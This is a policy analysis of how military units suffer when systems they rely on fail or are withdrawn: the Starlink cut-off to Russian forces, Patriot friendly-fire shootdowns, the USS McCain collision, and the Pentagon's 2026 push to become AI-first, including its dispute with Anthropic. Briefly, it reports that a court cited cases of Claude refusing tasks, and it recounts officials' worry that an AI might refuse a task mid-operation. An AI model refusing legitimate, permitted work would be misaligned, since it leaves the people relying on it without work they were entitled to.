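Many of the effects of losing a system appear only after the first hour. Suppose the five-person targeting cell works a ten-hour day, and strike planners use ten confirmed targets an hour. When the software goes down, the cell has 20 confirmed targets ready, and its analysts together can add one an hour by hand. Planners get their usual ten targets in each of the first two hours, three in the third, and one an hour after that.

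An exercise that restored the software after an hour would record no missed strikes. Over the whole first day, the cell supplies 30 targets, while the baseline cell supplies 40. On the second day it supplies 10, and its reversion loss grows from 10 targets to 30.

People also behave differently if they expect the system back soon. A brigade staff that needs 23 hours to write an order can spend a one-hour outage eating, sleeping or tidying its notes, and put off the hardest work until the tools return. Analysts can make up for missing colleagues by working as hard as they can for an hour, but few could keep up the Essex navigators' 18-hour days for weeks.

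A longer test could also reveal a smaller loss than the first hour suggests. The Essex did worst on its first day, and Brasher expects a brigade to find workarounds during a long outage. A short test is enough for an air defense crew, but a targeting cell should train without its AI for at least a week and record its output every hour, so the commander can see how far output falls and how much it recovers.

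## Wars and accidents in which forces lost or misjudged a system they relied on

In wartime, a force can lose a system without notice while an enemy is ready to exploit the loss, and few exercises reproduce those conditions. Russian forces in Ukraine lost Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in the same way within days in February 2026. Starlink is a communications network rather than AI, but Russian units had built it into much of their daily fighting.

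### What Russian units used Starlink for

SpaceX never officially supplied Starlink to Russia. The Moscow Times' *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia’s War Effort?* (2026) reports that terminals reached the front through grey-market dealers. Evidence of this emerged as early as 2024, according to The Insider's *No connection*, and buyers activated their accounts in the names of people in other countries. The terminals appealed because they were small, hard to jam and fast enough for live video.

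Russian forces used Starlink first of all for command. Reconnaissance drones sent video over it to command posts, where officers corrected artillery fire and directed small attack drones. Officers could also guide infantry. Russian assaults often depended on a few soldiers slipping between Ukrainian positions, and The Insider argues that this worked only if someone could steer the soldiers, supply them and support them with fire. A Ukrainian military expert told the outlet that soldiers in almost every trench had shared the same information. Some units mounted transmitters on horses to get a connection closer to the front.

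In November 2025, Russian units began putting satellite terminals on drones to control them. One type, the Molniya, is a cheap aircraft made partly of plywood and foam that has an average range of about 30 kilometers. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes how a satellite link let operators steer such drones much farther and choose moving targets. In January 2026, the Russian drone unit Rubikon claimed hits on vehicles and a train between 26 and more than 70 kilometers behind the front, mostly around a highway that supplied Ukrainian troops.

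### How Ukraine and SpaceX cut the terminals off

On January 27, drones struck a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed at least five people. Ukraine used the attack as its formal reason to act. By January 31, Starlink terminals in Ukraine were losing their signal above about 90 kilometers an hour, which stopped most drones from using them, but terminals in trenches still worked. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) explains that Ukrainian drones could keep flying because they had access to Starshield, SpaceX's military service.

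The second step was a whitelist of approved terminals. Ukrainian soldiers registered theirs in Delta, their battlefield management software, and civilians registered theirs through public service centers. SpaceX then disconnected every terminal not on the list. *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*, published by the Warsaw think tank OSW, dates the cut-off to February 5.

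Russian units tried to get back onto the list by paying Ukrainians to register terminals for them. One Russian drone channel claimed to know of 200 successes. Ukrainian hackers set up fake registration services, took nearly $6,000 in payments and collected details of 2,420 Russian terminals. Welsch adds in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV* that the operation gave Ukrainian intelligence the locations of numerous Russian units. A unit that had never used Starlink would have had no reason to reveal its position that way.

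### What replaced it

For several days, Russian units relied mainly on older equipment. On some parts of the front they had only radios, mostly Chinese civilian models that needed repeaters to reach beyond 10 to 15 kilometers. Ukrainian forces could listen to some of this traffic. Other units went back to wired field telephones, laid fiber-optic cable or built Wi-Fi bridges, which are chains of antennas that relay a signal. Ukrainian drone crews then attacked the antennas.

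OSW reports that mass deliveries of terminals for Russia's own Yamal and Express satellites had begun by February 9. These satellites orbit much higher than Starlink's, so the signal arrives with a delay. Soldiers complained that wind or snow could shift the dish and break the link, and that they needed the internet to get the code for setting it up. The dish was also large enough to give away a command post. One reviewer on a Russian channel said the connection was only good enough to send a message.

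Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, said that Russian forces had no working replacement for Starlink at their furthest forward positions or among their mobile drone crews, according to UNN's *Russian troops are looking for alternatives to Starlink at the front*. Larger drones could use a mesh network, in which each aircraft passes the signal to the next, but this required flying several specially equipped drones at once. In effect, Russia had a usable backup for higher headquarters but a poor one for soldiers in contact with the enemy.

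### How much fighting power Russia lost

The most specific estimate is that Russian drone attacks near the front became 20 to 40 percent less effective. Welsch states this as fact in his summary, but in the text he attributes it to one Ukrainian commander quoted in *The Independent*. It isn't clear what the commander meant by effectiveness, which could be hits per drone, hits per day or damage done. The commander also had a reason to praise the cut-off, since Ukraine needed SpaceX to keep enforcing the whitelist.

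A second Ukrainian estimate, that Russian forces lost half of their offensive capacity, is harder to reconcile with the number of attacks. The Ukrainian General Staff counted 338 combat engagements on February 1 and no more than 200 on any day from February 2 to 8, a drop of about 40 percent. But February 1 is a poor baseline, because the average for January and February was around 180 a day. Russian forces could still have lost capacity if each attack achieved less, which the count does not measure.

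The territorial figures vary even more. Euromaidan Press' *Almost all Russian coordination relied on illicit Starlink* reports that Ukraine retook 201 square kilometers from February 11 to 15, but the Ukrainian outlet does not say who calculated this. The Insider gives a similar figure, which it says was calculated from data from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank that urges more military aid for Ukraine. The Insider also gives a more cautious estimate of 49 square kilometers. Ukrainian media, citing military sources, reported up to 300.

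These numbers differ partly because sources disagree about who held the land beforehand. DeepState, a Ukrainian project that maps the front, marked the areas as a grey zone, where neither side had firm control. When Ukrainian soldiers enter a village that Russia never held, they advance without retaking territory.

Russian officials, by contrast, had an incentive to play down the damage. A deputy defense minister said the cut-off had not affected the drone forces, and the head of military communications said that only a few units had used Starlink, mostly to mislead the enemy. Russian pro-war bloggers rejected these statements and described chaos at the front. Their accounts carry more weight than either government's because the bloggers support Russia's war and still admitted a setback. But volunteers in the same circles were raising money for replacement equipment, so they had some reason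 to make the situation sound desperate.

Given all these accounts, it seems very likely that the cut-off seriously disrupted Russian command and drone strikes for at least several weeks. None of the percentages is reliable enough to use in a calculation about other forces.

### Other reasons for Ukraine's gains

At about the time Russian soldiers lost Starlink, Russia's own authorities restricted Telegram, a messaging app that many of the soldiers used to share information. The restrictions probably caused some of the disorganization, but their effect is hard to separate from that of losing Starlink, because soldiers had used Starlink to reach Telegram. After the cut-off, those who switched to the Yamal satellites also needed a paid service to get around the restrictions.

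Ukraine had also moved large contingents to the south, where it made its gains. Elsewhere, in the same days, Russian forces took more villages southeast of Sloviansk, captured the town of Shakhove after months of fighting and regained parts of Kupiansk, according to OSW. If losing Starlink had been enough to stop Russian units, they should have struggled there too.

One explanation is that many Russian assaults needed little connectivity. A few soldiers can walk toward a tree line that an officer showed them on a map beforehand. This is consistent with The Insider's argument that infiltration depended on live guidance. Soldiers could still set out without a video link, but their officers would find it harder to redirect them or send help. That weakness might matter little until the enemy counterattacked, which could be why it was most visible in the sector where Ukraine had extra troops.

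Russia also still had weapons that did not need Starlink. A Ukrainian spokesman in the south said Russian forces there were making fewer strikes with small drones and dropping more glide bombs. Across Ukraine, Russia launched an average of 181 long-range drones a night in February, 27 percent more than in January. The estimated loss of 20 to 40 percent therefore applies to one kind of weapon near the front, and commanders partly made up for it with other weapons.

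The effect outlasted the initial confusion. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukraine took more territory than it lost in the last two weeks of February, its first net gain since 2023.

### How far Russia had recovered by late 2026

Ukrainian commanders disagreed about how long Russia would take to replace Starlink. One expected it to need about six months to find an alternative. Welsch reports a forecast that Russia might have replacements in place within one or two months but would take three to five years to match Starlink's efficiency.

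By November, Russia was using its own low-orbit satellite network, Rassvet, for military communications over Ukraine. *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (Reuters, in The Straits Times) reports that Russia had launched 32 of these satellites in 2026, while Starlink has more than 10,000. Coverage was intermittent, and a security expert in Kyiv estimated that Russia had at least two good connection periods a day, each lasting more than an hour. A drone unit can plan a strike for one of those periods, but a command post needs a connection throughout a battle.

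In December, Ukrainian intelligence said its specialists had found satellite communications equipment inside a Molniya drone, which they took as evidence that Russia was controlling drones through the Rassvet satellite network. Defense Express' *Ukraine Finds Evidence russia Uses Rassvet Satellite Network for Military Drone Operations* notes that it was unclear how widely Russia was doing this. Most of this information comes from Ukrainian officials who want the United States to sanction the companies behind Rassvet, so they may overstate how good the network is.

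Russian forces therefore appear to have partly recovered after ten months. Their territorial gains had almost stopped by November, but Reuters describes the loss of Starlink as one of several reasons for the change in momentum. Much less public evidence shows how forward infantry were communicating by then. They may have rebuilt much of what they needed with cable and radio, which do not depend on new satellites.

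### Worse off than without Starlink?

All these estimates compare Russian units after the cut-off with the same units before it, not with units that had never used Starlink, so none measures a reversion loss.

Suppose a drone unit hit 100 targets a month with Starlink. After the reported fall of 20 to 40 percent, it would hit between 60 and 80. If a unit that never had Starlink would have hit 70, the first unit could be anywhere from ten targets a month worse off to ten better off. Even if the reported figure is exactly right, it can't show whether losing Starlink left the unit worse off than never having had it.

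The war correspondent Alexander Sladkov wrote that control on parts of the Russian front had "rolled back to 2022", and a mobilized soldier compared the situation to the first half of 2023. Taken literally, this means the units were back where they had begun. The baseline force, however, is a Russian army that reached February 2026 without Starlink, not the army of 2022. It would have spent the intervening years finding other ways to communicate, and would probably have laid more cable, bought more satellite dishes and trained more soldiers to use them. The real units had to do much of this in a few weeks, under attack.

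The answer probably differs between the three main things that Starlink did.

| Use of Starlink | After the cut-off | A force that never had it | Likely reversion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering drones far behind the front | Mostly stopped | Could not have done it on the same scale | Little or none |
| Sending live video to command posts | Cable and slower satellites, mainly at higher levels | Slower links, but already installed and practised | Moderate, until units had built replacements |
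| Guiding small groups of infantry | Mostly voice radio | Probably different tactics, designed for voice radio | Possibly large, until tactics changed |

For deep drone strikes, the satellite link brought Russian units almost nothing but benefit. They had used terminals on drones for only about three months, and they still had glide bombs and fiber-optic drones after losing the link. The loss took away a new advantage but did not leave them clearly weaker than if they had never had it.

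Command is the more likely case of a reversion loss. Units had spread out in small groups, assuming that someone could watch and guide them, so the cut-off left them with tactics that suited equipment they no longer had. This is the doctrine route, as with the strike aircraft already flying when the targeting cell's list runs out. Skill decay probably mattered less, because soldiers who had fought in 2022 had used radios and telephones within the past few years. Casualties were heavy, however, and many of the replacements had not.

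Easy access to Starlink may also have delayed Russia's own satellite network by making it seem less urgent. Russia had planned to launch 16 Rassvet satellites by the end of 2025 but missed that date. After the Starlink cut-off, it launched 32 in two batches, and a Ukrainian intelligence official said the work was moving much faster than originally planned. Production problems could explain the earlier delay equally well.

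Some Russian units were probably worse off for several weeks than if they had never relied on Starlink. Russia is much less likely to have lost overall from using it, because its forces had already benefited for months or years. Decisive losses in those few weeks would have outweighed that benefit, but nothing suggests that the losses were decisive.

### When Ukraine lost speed on the same network

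Ukraine depended on SpaceX even more heavily, and its own forces faced restrictions in October 2026. On October 14, Ukrainian drones using Starshield began losing their connections above 160 kilometers an hour. The threshold fell to between 60 and 80 kilometers an hour the next day and rose again the day after. Unnamed sources told Western media that the White House, which was in a dispute with President Zelensky, had ordered the restrictions.

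*Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that an open-source research project counted 71 percent fewer hits on Russian equipment on the first day than the average for the previous month. A single day's count can be misleading, partly because commanders may have postponed missions until they knew what was wrong. Another commander said his unit lost drones worth more than $1 million that night. Crews had to keep testing how fast their drones could fly without losing the signal, and slower drones were easier for Russian gunners to hit. The soldiers in the Ivy Mass exercise had similar trouble with a network that worked badly but had not gone down.

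Air defense suffered far less. Ukraine's interceptor drones also need Starshield to reach fast targets, but the share of Russian jet-powered drones that Ukraine shot down fell only from 77 to about 74 percent between October 14 and 24, according to UNN's *Starshield outages reduced the Ukrainian Armed Forces' interception of Russian drones*. Ukraine had many other kinds of air defense to use against these drones, but no full substitute for Starshield in long-range strikes on moving vehicles. The percentages for strikes and interceptions measure different things over different periods, but the contrast fits the idea that redundancy limits the harm from losing one system.

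The restrictions ended on October 24, but Zelensky said in November that they had returned. *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack* (Hourani, 2026) describes them as a partial extension of an existing ban on using Starshield against targets inside Russia. Later that month, two unnamed Ukrainian military sources said that medium-range drone units were suffering heavy losses and canceling some missions (Myronyshena, 2026, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*).

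In both cases, a supplier ended or limited the service. An enemy can also defeat a system directly. Russian jamming, for example, made some of Ukraine's satellite-guided shells and bombs far less accurate. For the soldiers, losing Starlink through a supplier's decision was little different from losing it to an enemy attack. Kyiv persuaded SpaceX to act in February, and Ukrainian units then attacked while Russian command was in disorder. A planner who estimates the defeat probability should count a supplier's decision alongside hacking and jamming, especially now that the Pentagon has had an AI supplier withdraw.

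AI could also reduce a force's dependence on a communications network. Kuragina concludes that Ukraine's most realistic alternative to Starshield is to combine several communications channels with drones that can operate autonomously. A drone that can recognize its own target needs its operator's video link less, though it would then depend on software that a good decoy might fool.

### Patriot missiles that hit friendly aircraft

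During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot, a ground-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, sometimes gave its crews wrong information. On March 23, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. An American F-16 pilot later destroyed a Patriot radar that had targeted his aircraft, but nobody was hurt. On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

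The software misidentified both of the aircraft that were shot down and gave the operators no sign that it was wrong. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for the war that planners had expected, in which many missiles would arrive at once and a crew that stopped to check each one would be too late. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the first 30 days.

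Suppose Patriot's software mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, and every flight passes a Patriot radar. In an exercise with 100 missiles and 100 friendly flights, it would probably make no such mistake, and the crew would learn that a missile warning is almost always right. In Iraq, the same error rate would produce about 41 false warnings and nine real ones, so a crew that still trusted every warning would be wrong about four times out of five.

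The panel also found that the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones had performed very poorly. Training exercises before the war had revealed the same problem, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It criticized the assumption that radars, command aircraft and missile batteries routinely shared data, when in practice a Patriot battery could be operating almost alone. Planners had built their doctrine around this network and the identification system, and neither worked as they assumed.

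The British Ministry of Defence's investigation into the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the battery's crew had no direct link to its headquarters and lacked one set of codes for recognizing friendly aircraft, because its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. The Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed too. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they had to cover weapons from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent toward its base fit them.

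The crew believed a missile was coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered generic threats but included little on the threats they would face in Iraq or on spotting false alarms. Investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the aircraft they had mistaken for a missile would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it.

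The operators did what the Army had taught them and had little information that could have shown them the software was wrong, so it would be unfair to blame the shootings simply on their carelessness. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot crews after the war, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that crews needed real expertise in air defense to supervise the automation, and that routine drills did not provide it. Bainbridge had made much the same point about plant operators twenty years before the shootings.

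Patriot probably did not leave the coalition worse off than it would have been with no missile defense. The Defense Science Board judged that eight of Patriot's nine engagements with ballistic missiles had succeeded and that the ninth probably had. A single missile can kill many people. One that hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia in 1991 killed 28 soldiers. The shootings are therefore weak evidence for the full claim about reversion loss.

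The friendly-fire shootdowns are better evidence against how the Army used Patriot than against Patriot itself. The useful comparison is with the same missiles operated by crews with more control and better training. The panel recommended this, along with changes to the software and displays to support it. Such crews might have taken slightly longer to fire at real missiles, which would matter in a heavy attack, but the delay would probably have been worth accepting against nine missiles in 30 days. More control would have done little to help the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, though, if it still had no working link to anyone who could identify the aircraft.

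### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

In August 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The ship's touch-screen controls let sailors steer it or change its speed from several consoles. The captain saw that the helmsman was having trouble doing both jobs and ordered another sailor to take over the speed control. While transferring the speed control, the crew accidentally transferred the steering as well.

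The helmsman thought the steering had failed, but it was working from the console next to him. The crew then slowed only one propeller shaft, which turned the ship toward the tanker. They worked out what had happened about three minutes after the first report of lost steering, too late to avoid the collision.

The Navy found that the sailors at the controls did not know the system well enough. Some were on temporary assignment from a cruiser with different steering controls, and the Navy had not trained them adequately on the new ones. The National Transportation Safety Board also criticized the design of the controls and the captain's use of a backup mode that let sailors at one console take the steering from another. The Navy later decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers.

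Sailors using a traditional wheel and throttles would have been much less likely to make this mistake. The collision is therefore a plausible case of new equipment leaving a crew worse off in an emergency. However, the crew also broke basic rules for navigating in heavy traffic, and an untrained crew with older controls might still have collided for another reason.

### What carries over to AI

None of these systems is modern AI. Starlink carries information, the Patriot of 2003 classified objects using rules that engineers had written, and the *McCain*'s consoles passed on sailors' commands. People also remember these cases because something went wrong, so the cases can't show how often dependence ends badly.

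Patriot is the closest parallel to AI targeting software. In both, a person sees a label and has little time to decide whether to trust it. False alarms also make up a larger share of any classifier's detections when there are few real targets among many harmless objects. An AI system that performs well on a test set with many missile launchers could produce mostly false alarms in a region where launchers are rare.

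The cause of an error would probably be harder to find with AI. After Patriot shot down the Tornado, investigators could read the software's criteria and see that they were too broad. A neural network learns from examples and has no such criteria to read. Its behavior may also change with each update, so what a crew has learned about its mistakes can quickly go out of date. But developers can retrain a model on new examples within days or weeks, so some errors could be faster to correct than they were on Patriot.

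The *McCain* collision is relevant to AI mainly because the crew thought a system had failed when it had not. Analysts who do not understand their software could make the same mistake and abandon a working system in the middle of a battle. Training therefore has to teach them to recognize when the AI is still working as well as when it has failed.

Soldiers did not rely on Starlink to think for them, so losing it left their judgment largely intact. Analysts who lose AI software after years of approving its output might have to recover a skill as well as find new equipment, and their reversion loss could be larger than anything the Russian units suffered. But a force can keep a copy of an AI model on its own servers if the contract allows it, which it can't do with a network of 10,000 satellites. The supplier could then refuse to provide updates but could not switch the model off overnight.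 A force that reaches its AI only through a company's data center could lose it as quickly as the Russian units lost Starlink.

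## Official records of how far the US military is reorganizing around AI

Losing Starlink seems to have hurt Russian units most where they had changed their tactics to suit it. Official records can show whether American forces are similarly changing to suit AI. The most important record is the AI strategy that the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) issued on January 9, 2026. In this six-page memorandum, Secretary Pete Hegseth orders every part of the military to become "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). Classified annexes contain further orders.

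### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth wants staffs to ask how they would have designed their workflows, tactics and operational concepts if today's AI had already existed, and then to rebuild them that way. He writes that adding AI to existing workflows is not enough. This is the doctrine route to a reversion loss, because planners who build everything around the software's output have no workable procedure when the software fails. Keeping the old procedures on file and rehearsing them would limit the damage, but Hegseth does not tell units to do so.

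Redesign could also reduce redundancy, because a procedure built around the software may leave fifteen of the hypothetical targeting cell's twenty analysts with nothing to do. Hegseth does not order staff cuts, though. He orders the recruitment and retention of more technical people, using special pay where necessary. An official could cite the memorandum to justify a smaller planning section, but he would be making that decision himself.

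Some units have begun to work this way. The 101st Airborne brigade planned with AI throughout a training rotation in April, and the Army decided in July to spread its new command network. The memorandum may not have prompted either.

Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon's cost assessment office to review the funding of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems. This could speed up skill decay, since a commander who plans a week of manual targeting risks losing funding for the exercise. The commander could probably avoid a review by using AI for the first half and switching it off for the second, which would also be better practice for a real AI failure. It is unclear how many exercises the office has reviewed, or whether any has lost funding.

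An order about metrics could have a similar effect. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office must measure how much people use each AI system and how much it helps their missions, and funding will depend largely on these figures. Usage is much easier to measure than how much a system helps. If the targeting cell works by hand one day in five to keep up its skills, its usage falls by a fifth and the software looks less valuable, so a program manager has a reason to discourage manual work.

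The latest commercial models are supposed to reach troops within 30 days of public release, and Hegseth made this a main criterion for buying them. Quick updates can fix weaknesses, but they leave little time for testing and can make analysts' knowledge of a model's errors outdated. A six-month trial measuring a unit's reversion loss might finish after the force had replaced the model.

The department has been slower than this with at least one supplier. On February 9, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its whole workforce. The department announced that it had arrived on August 31, almost seven months later, according to Fortune (2026). Connecting a new supplier is probably harder than updating a model already in place, so later updates may be faster.

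### Testing and the sentence on speed

Hegseth wants to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation, certification and contracting. His sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit" rapid fielding, which suggests that he sees testing rules themselves as obstacles, though the wording could also mean obstacles to testing. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law.

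Waiving a test makes it less likely that anyone will discover a loss of analysts' skills or staff, or how easily an enemy could defeat the system, before units rely on that system. The waiver does not itself cause the loss of skills or staff.

Hegseth justifies the hurry by claiming that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it, though officials also use the word for agreement between offices. On the usual meaning, he is accepting that some systems will misbehave. He does not mention there that an enemy could disable a system that behaves as intended, or discuss what a unit could still do afterwards. He also does not estimate how large either risk is, although his comparison depends on both.

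### Orders that could limit dependence

Other orders in the memorandum could reduce the harm from losing a system. Program managers must buy AI with modular designs and documented interfaces, so that another company can replace a component without the original contractor's help. If one supplier's model failed, a targeting cell could then switch to another supplier's, as in the second row of its PACE plan.

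New contracts must also allow "any lawful use" of the AI. This requirement is meant to keep a supplier's restrictions from hindering an operation, and preventing that would lower one part of the defeat probability. However, the department may lose a supplier that refuses the terms.

One of Hegseth's seven priority projects, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to test ways of fighting "with and against" AI. Troops who practise defeating an opponent's AI may also learn how their own could be defeated, but they would still need separate practice at working without AI.

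| Order | Route to a reversion loss | Known progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign workflows and concepts around AI | Doctrine, and redundancy if staffs shrink | Some units plan with AI throughout |
| Review funding of exercises without AI | Skill decay | Unclear |
| Fund AI systems according to use and impact | Skill decay | Use is growing, effect on funding unclear |
| Field new models within 30 days | Skill decay, as knowledge of a model's errors goes out of date | ChatGPT took almost seven months |
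| Waive testing rules not set by law | None directly, but losses are harder to discover | Unclear |
| Buy modular systems | None directly, but a failed component is easier to replace | Eight vendors of frontier models authorized |

### Maven in headquarters and at war

The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, is the real system most like the targeting cell's software. All of the military's combatant commands, its top-level operational headquarters, were using it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

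On March 9, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, a formal program with its own long-term funding. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) gives a deadline of September 30, the end of the fiscal year. The order alone does not establish that the department met the deadline.

DefenseScoop (2026) reports that Feinberg wrote that the change would allow "enterprise-wide integration". Commanders are more likely to rebuild their procedures around a system they expect to keep for decades, so permanent status could increase dependence. But stable funding could reduce the danger if the program spent some of it on local servers, backup models and drills with the system turned off.

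American forces used Maven in the war against Iran, in which Claude helped produce roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, analysts used Maven to organize satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and other language models to identify possible targets. Officials also used the technology for one-page briefs that went up the chain of command.

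Software that picks out possible targets helps choose an action, and limited laboratory evidence suggests that manual performance suffers most when automation provides this kind of help. The first day's output shows that Maven and Claude were important to the campaign, but not how many targets the same analysts could have found by hand or whether that number had fallen since they got the software.

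### Counting the users of GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil has spread much faster than Maven could, because anyone in the department can use it for office work. When the platform opened in December 2025, 80,000 personnel were using commercial AI tools. It had 1.2 million "discrete users" in late April (DefenseScoop, 2026), 1.5 million by mid-June (DefenseScoop, 2026), and 1.7 million by the end of August, in a workforce of about three million.

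If these rounded figures are comparable, growth slowed from about 42,000 new users a week in the spring to about 17,000 a week in the summer. "User" may include people who tried the platform only once. A June article in Fortune (2026) reported that fewer than half of the department's employees were using AI and that the quality of the work was still in doubt.

Officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, had very different experiences. One refuses to look at any work from their team that hasn't been run through AI at least once, reasoning that using AI is a skill people have to learn. That is fair, but the team has no similar rule requiring it to sometimes work without AI.

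Another official can do in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription what takes four hours on government systems. This official also complained about not being able to build AI agents on GenAI.mil, although a department task force was teaching sailors to build them there in July. Someone who finds the official tools this limited is unlikely to depend on them yet.

Official documents record orders, purchases and accounts, which can't show whether a unit has lost the ability to work without AI. A targeting cell that kept and drilled its twenty analysts could have as many Maven accounts per person as a cell that cut fifteen of its twenty. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to know how many people each cell used to have and watch the analysts work with the software off.

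### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Some of the people best placed to organize such tests have lost their jobs. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently checks whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46, as Military Times (2025) reported. He also ended the contracts of 100 to 200 supporting staff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

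Hegseth said he ordered the cut because a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected it to save more than $300 million a year. He did not cite AI as a reason, and the order came more than seven months before the AI strategy, so the cut is not an example of software replacing staff.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

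In a letter to Hegseth, members of the armed services committees who oppose the cuts quote more of the audit (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The number of programs under oversight fell from 265 to 173. Authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, a larger drop than in the staff figures because some posts had been vacant. Some staff also spent about two months without access to central test data, which a contractor had managed.

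The office went from overseeing about 2.8 programs per staff member to 3.8, an increase of about a third. If the contractors are included, the number of programs per person roughly tripled or quadrupled. The larger increase is probably closer to what the remaining staff experienced, because the contractors did much of the technical analysis.

Fast-track programs are a particular gap in the office's oversight. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them, but Military Times (2026) reports that its list included only 15 by February 2026. The audit put the total at roughly 110. The auditors said the services might be using fast-track procedures to avoid operational testing. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), they also warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented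 shortfalls".

These figures cover weapons of every kind, so they don't show how many AI systems have escaped scrutiny. The services and the Chief Digital and AI Office also test AI. But their leaders are under orders to field it quickly, whereas DOT&E reports separately to the secretary and to Congress. The public can also check less of DOT&E's work, because its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31, 2026, according to the letter.

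### The dispute with Anthropic

The military was relying on one company's AI for its classified work well before the January strategy. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic said in 2024 that it was the first company to put a frontier model on classified government networks. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude was still the only one available on the military's classified systems in February 2026.

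Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he grasped the risk after American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Anthropic's AI. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. Michael told a podcast that he wondered what would happen if the software went down or refused a task during the next such fight, Fortune (2026) reported. He called it a "whoa moment" for Pentagon leaders to realize they depended so heavily on one provider and had no alternative.

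The Pentagon and Anthropic were already negotiating over what the military could do with Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable, and mass surveillance of Americans, which it said violated their rights. The Pentagon replied that no vendor should "insert itself into the chain of command", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions (Fortune, 2026).

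On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth wrote that American forces would not be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Anthropic called the designation unlawful and sued.

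The courts split because the government had used two different laws. In August, a federal judge in California rejected one designation as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account sympathetic to Anthropic, explains that the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter its government model after delivery. The court still found a risk because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also cited cases in which Claude had refused tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved them.

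Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### How long it took to replace Claude

Hegseth allowed six months for the change of supplier, and the war with Iran began the next day. In mid-March the department's chief digital officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products it was using against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some users warned that the replacement could take much longer than six months, as the title of Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) indicates. The Marine Corps, by contrast, told Janes on March 20 that it would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will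 not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

The department missed its late-August deadline. On September 10 Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago". But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was still in use around the end of September, including in Maven and in operations against Iran. Both accounts could be partly true if some Maven functions or networks switched before others. Michael had a reason to make the transition sound smooth, and some of the anonymous sources were contractors who may have had reasons to make it sound difficult.

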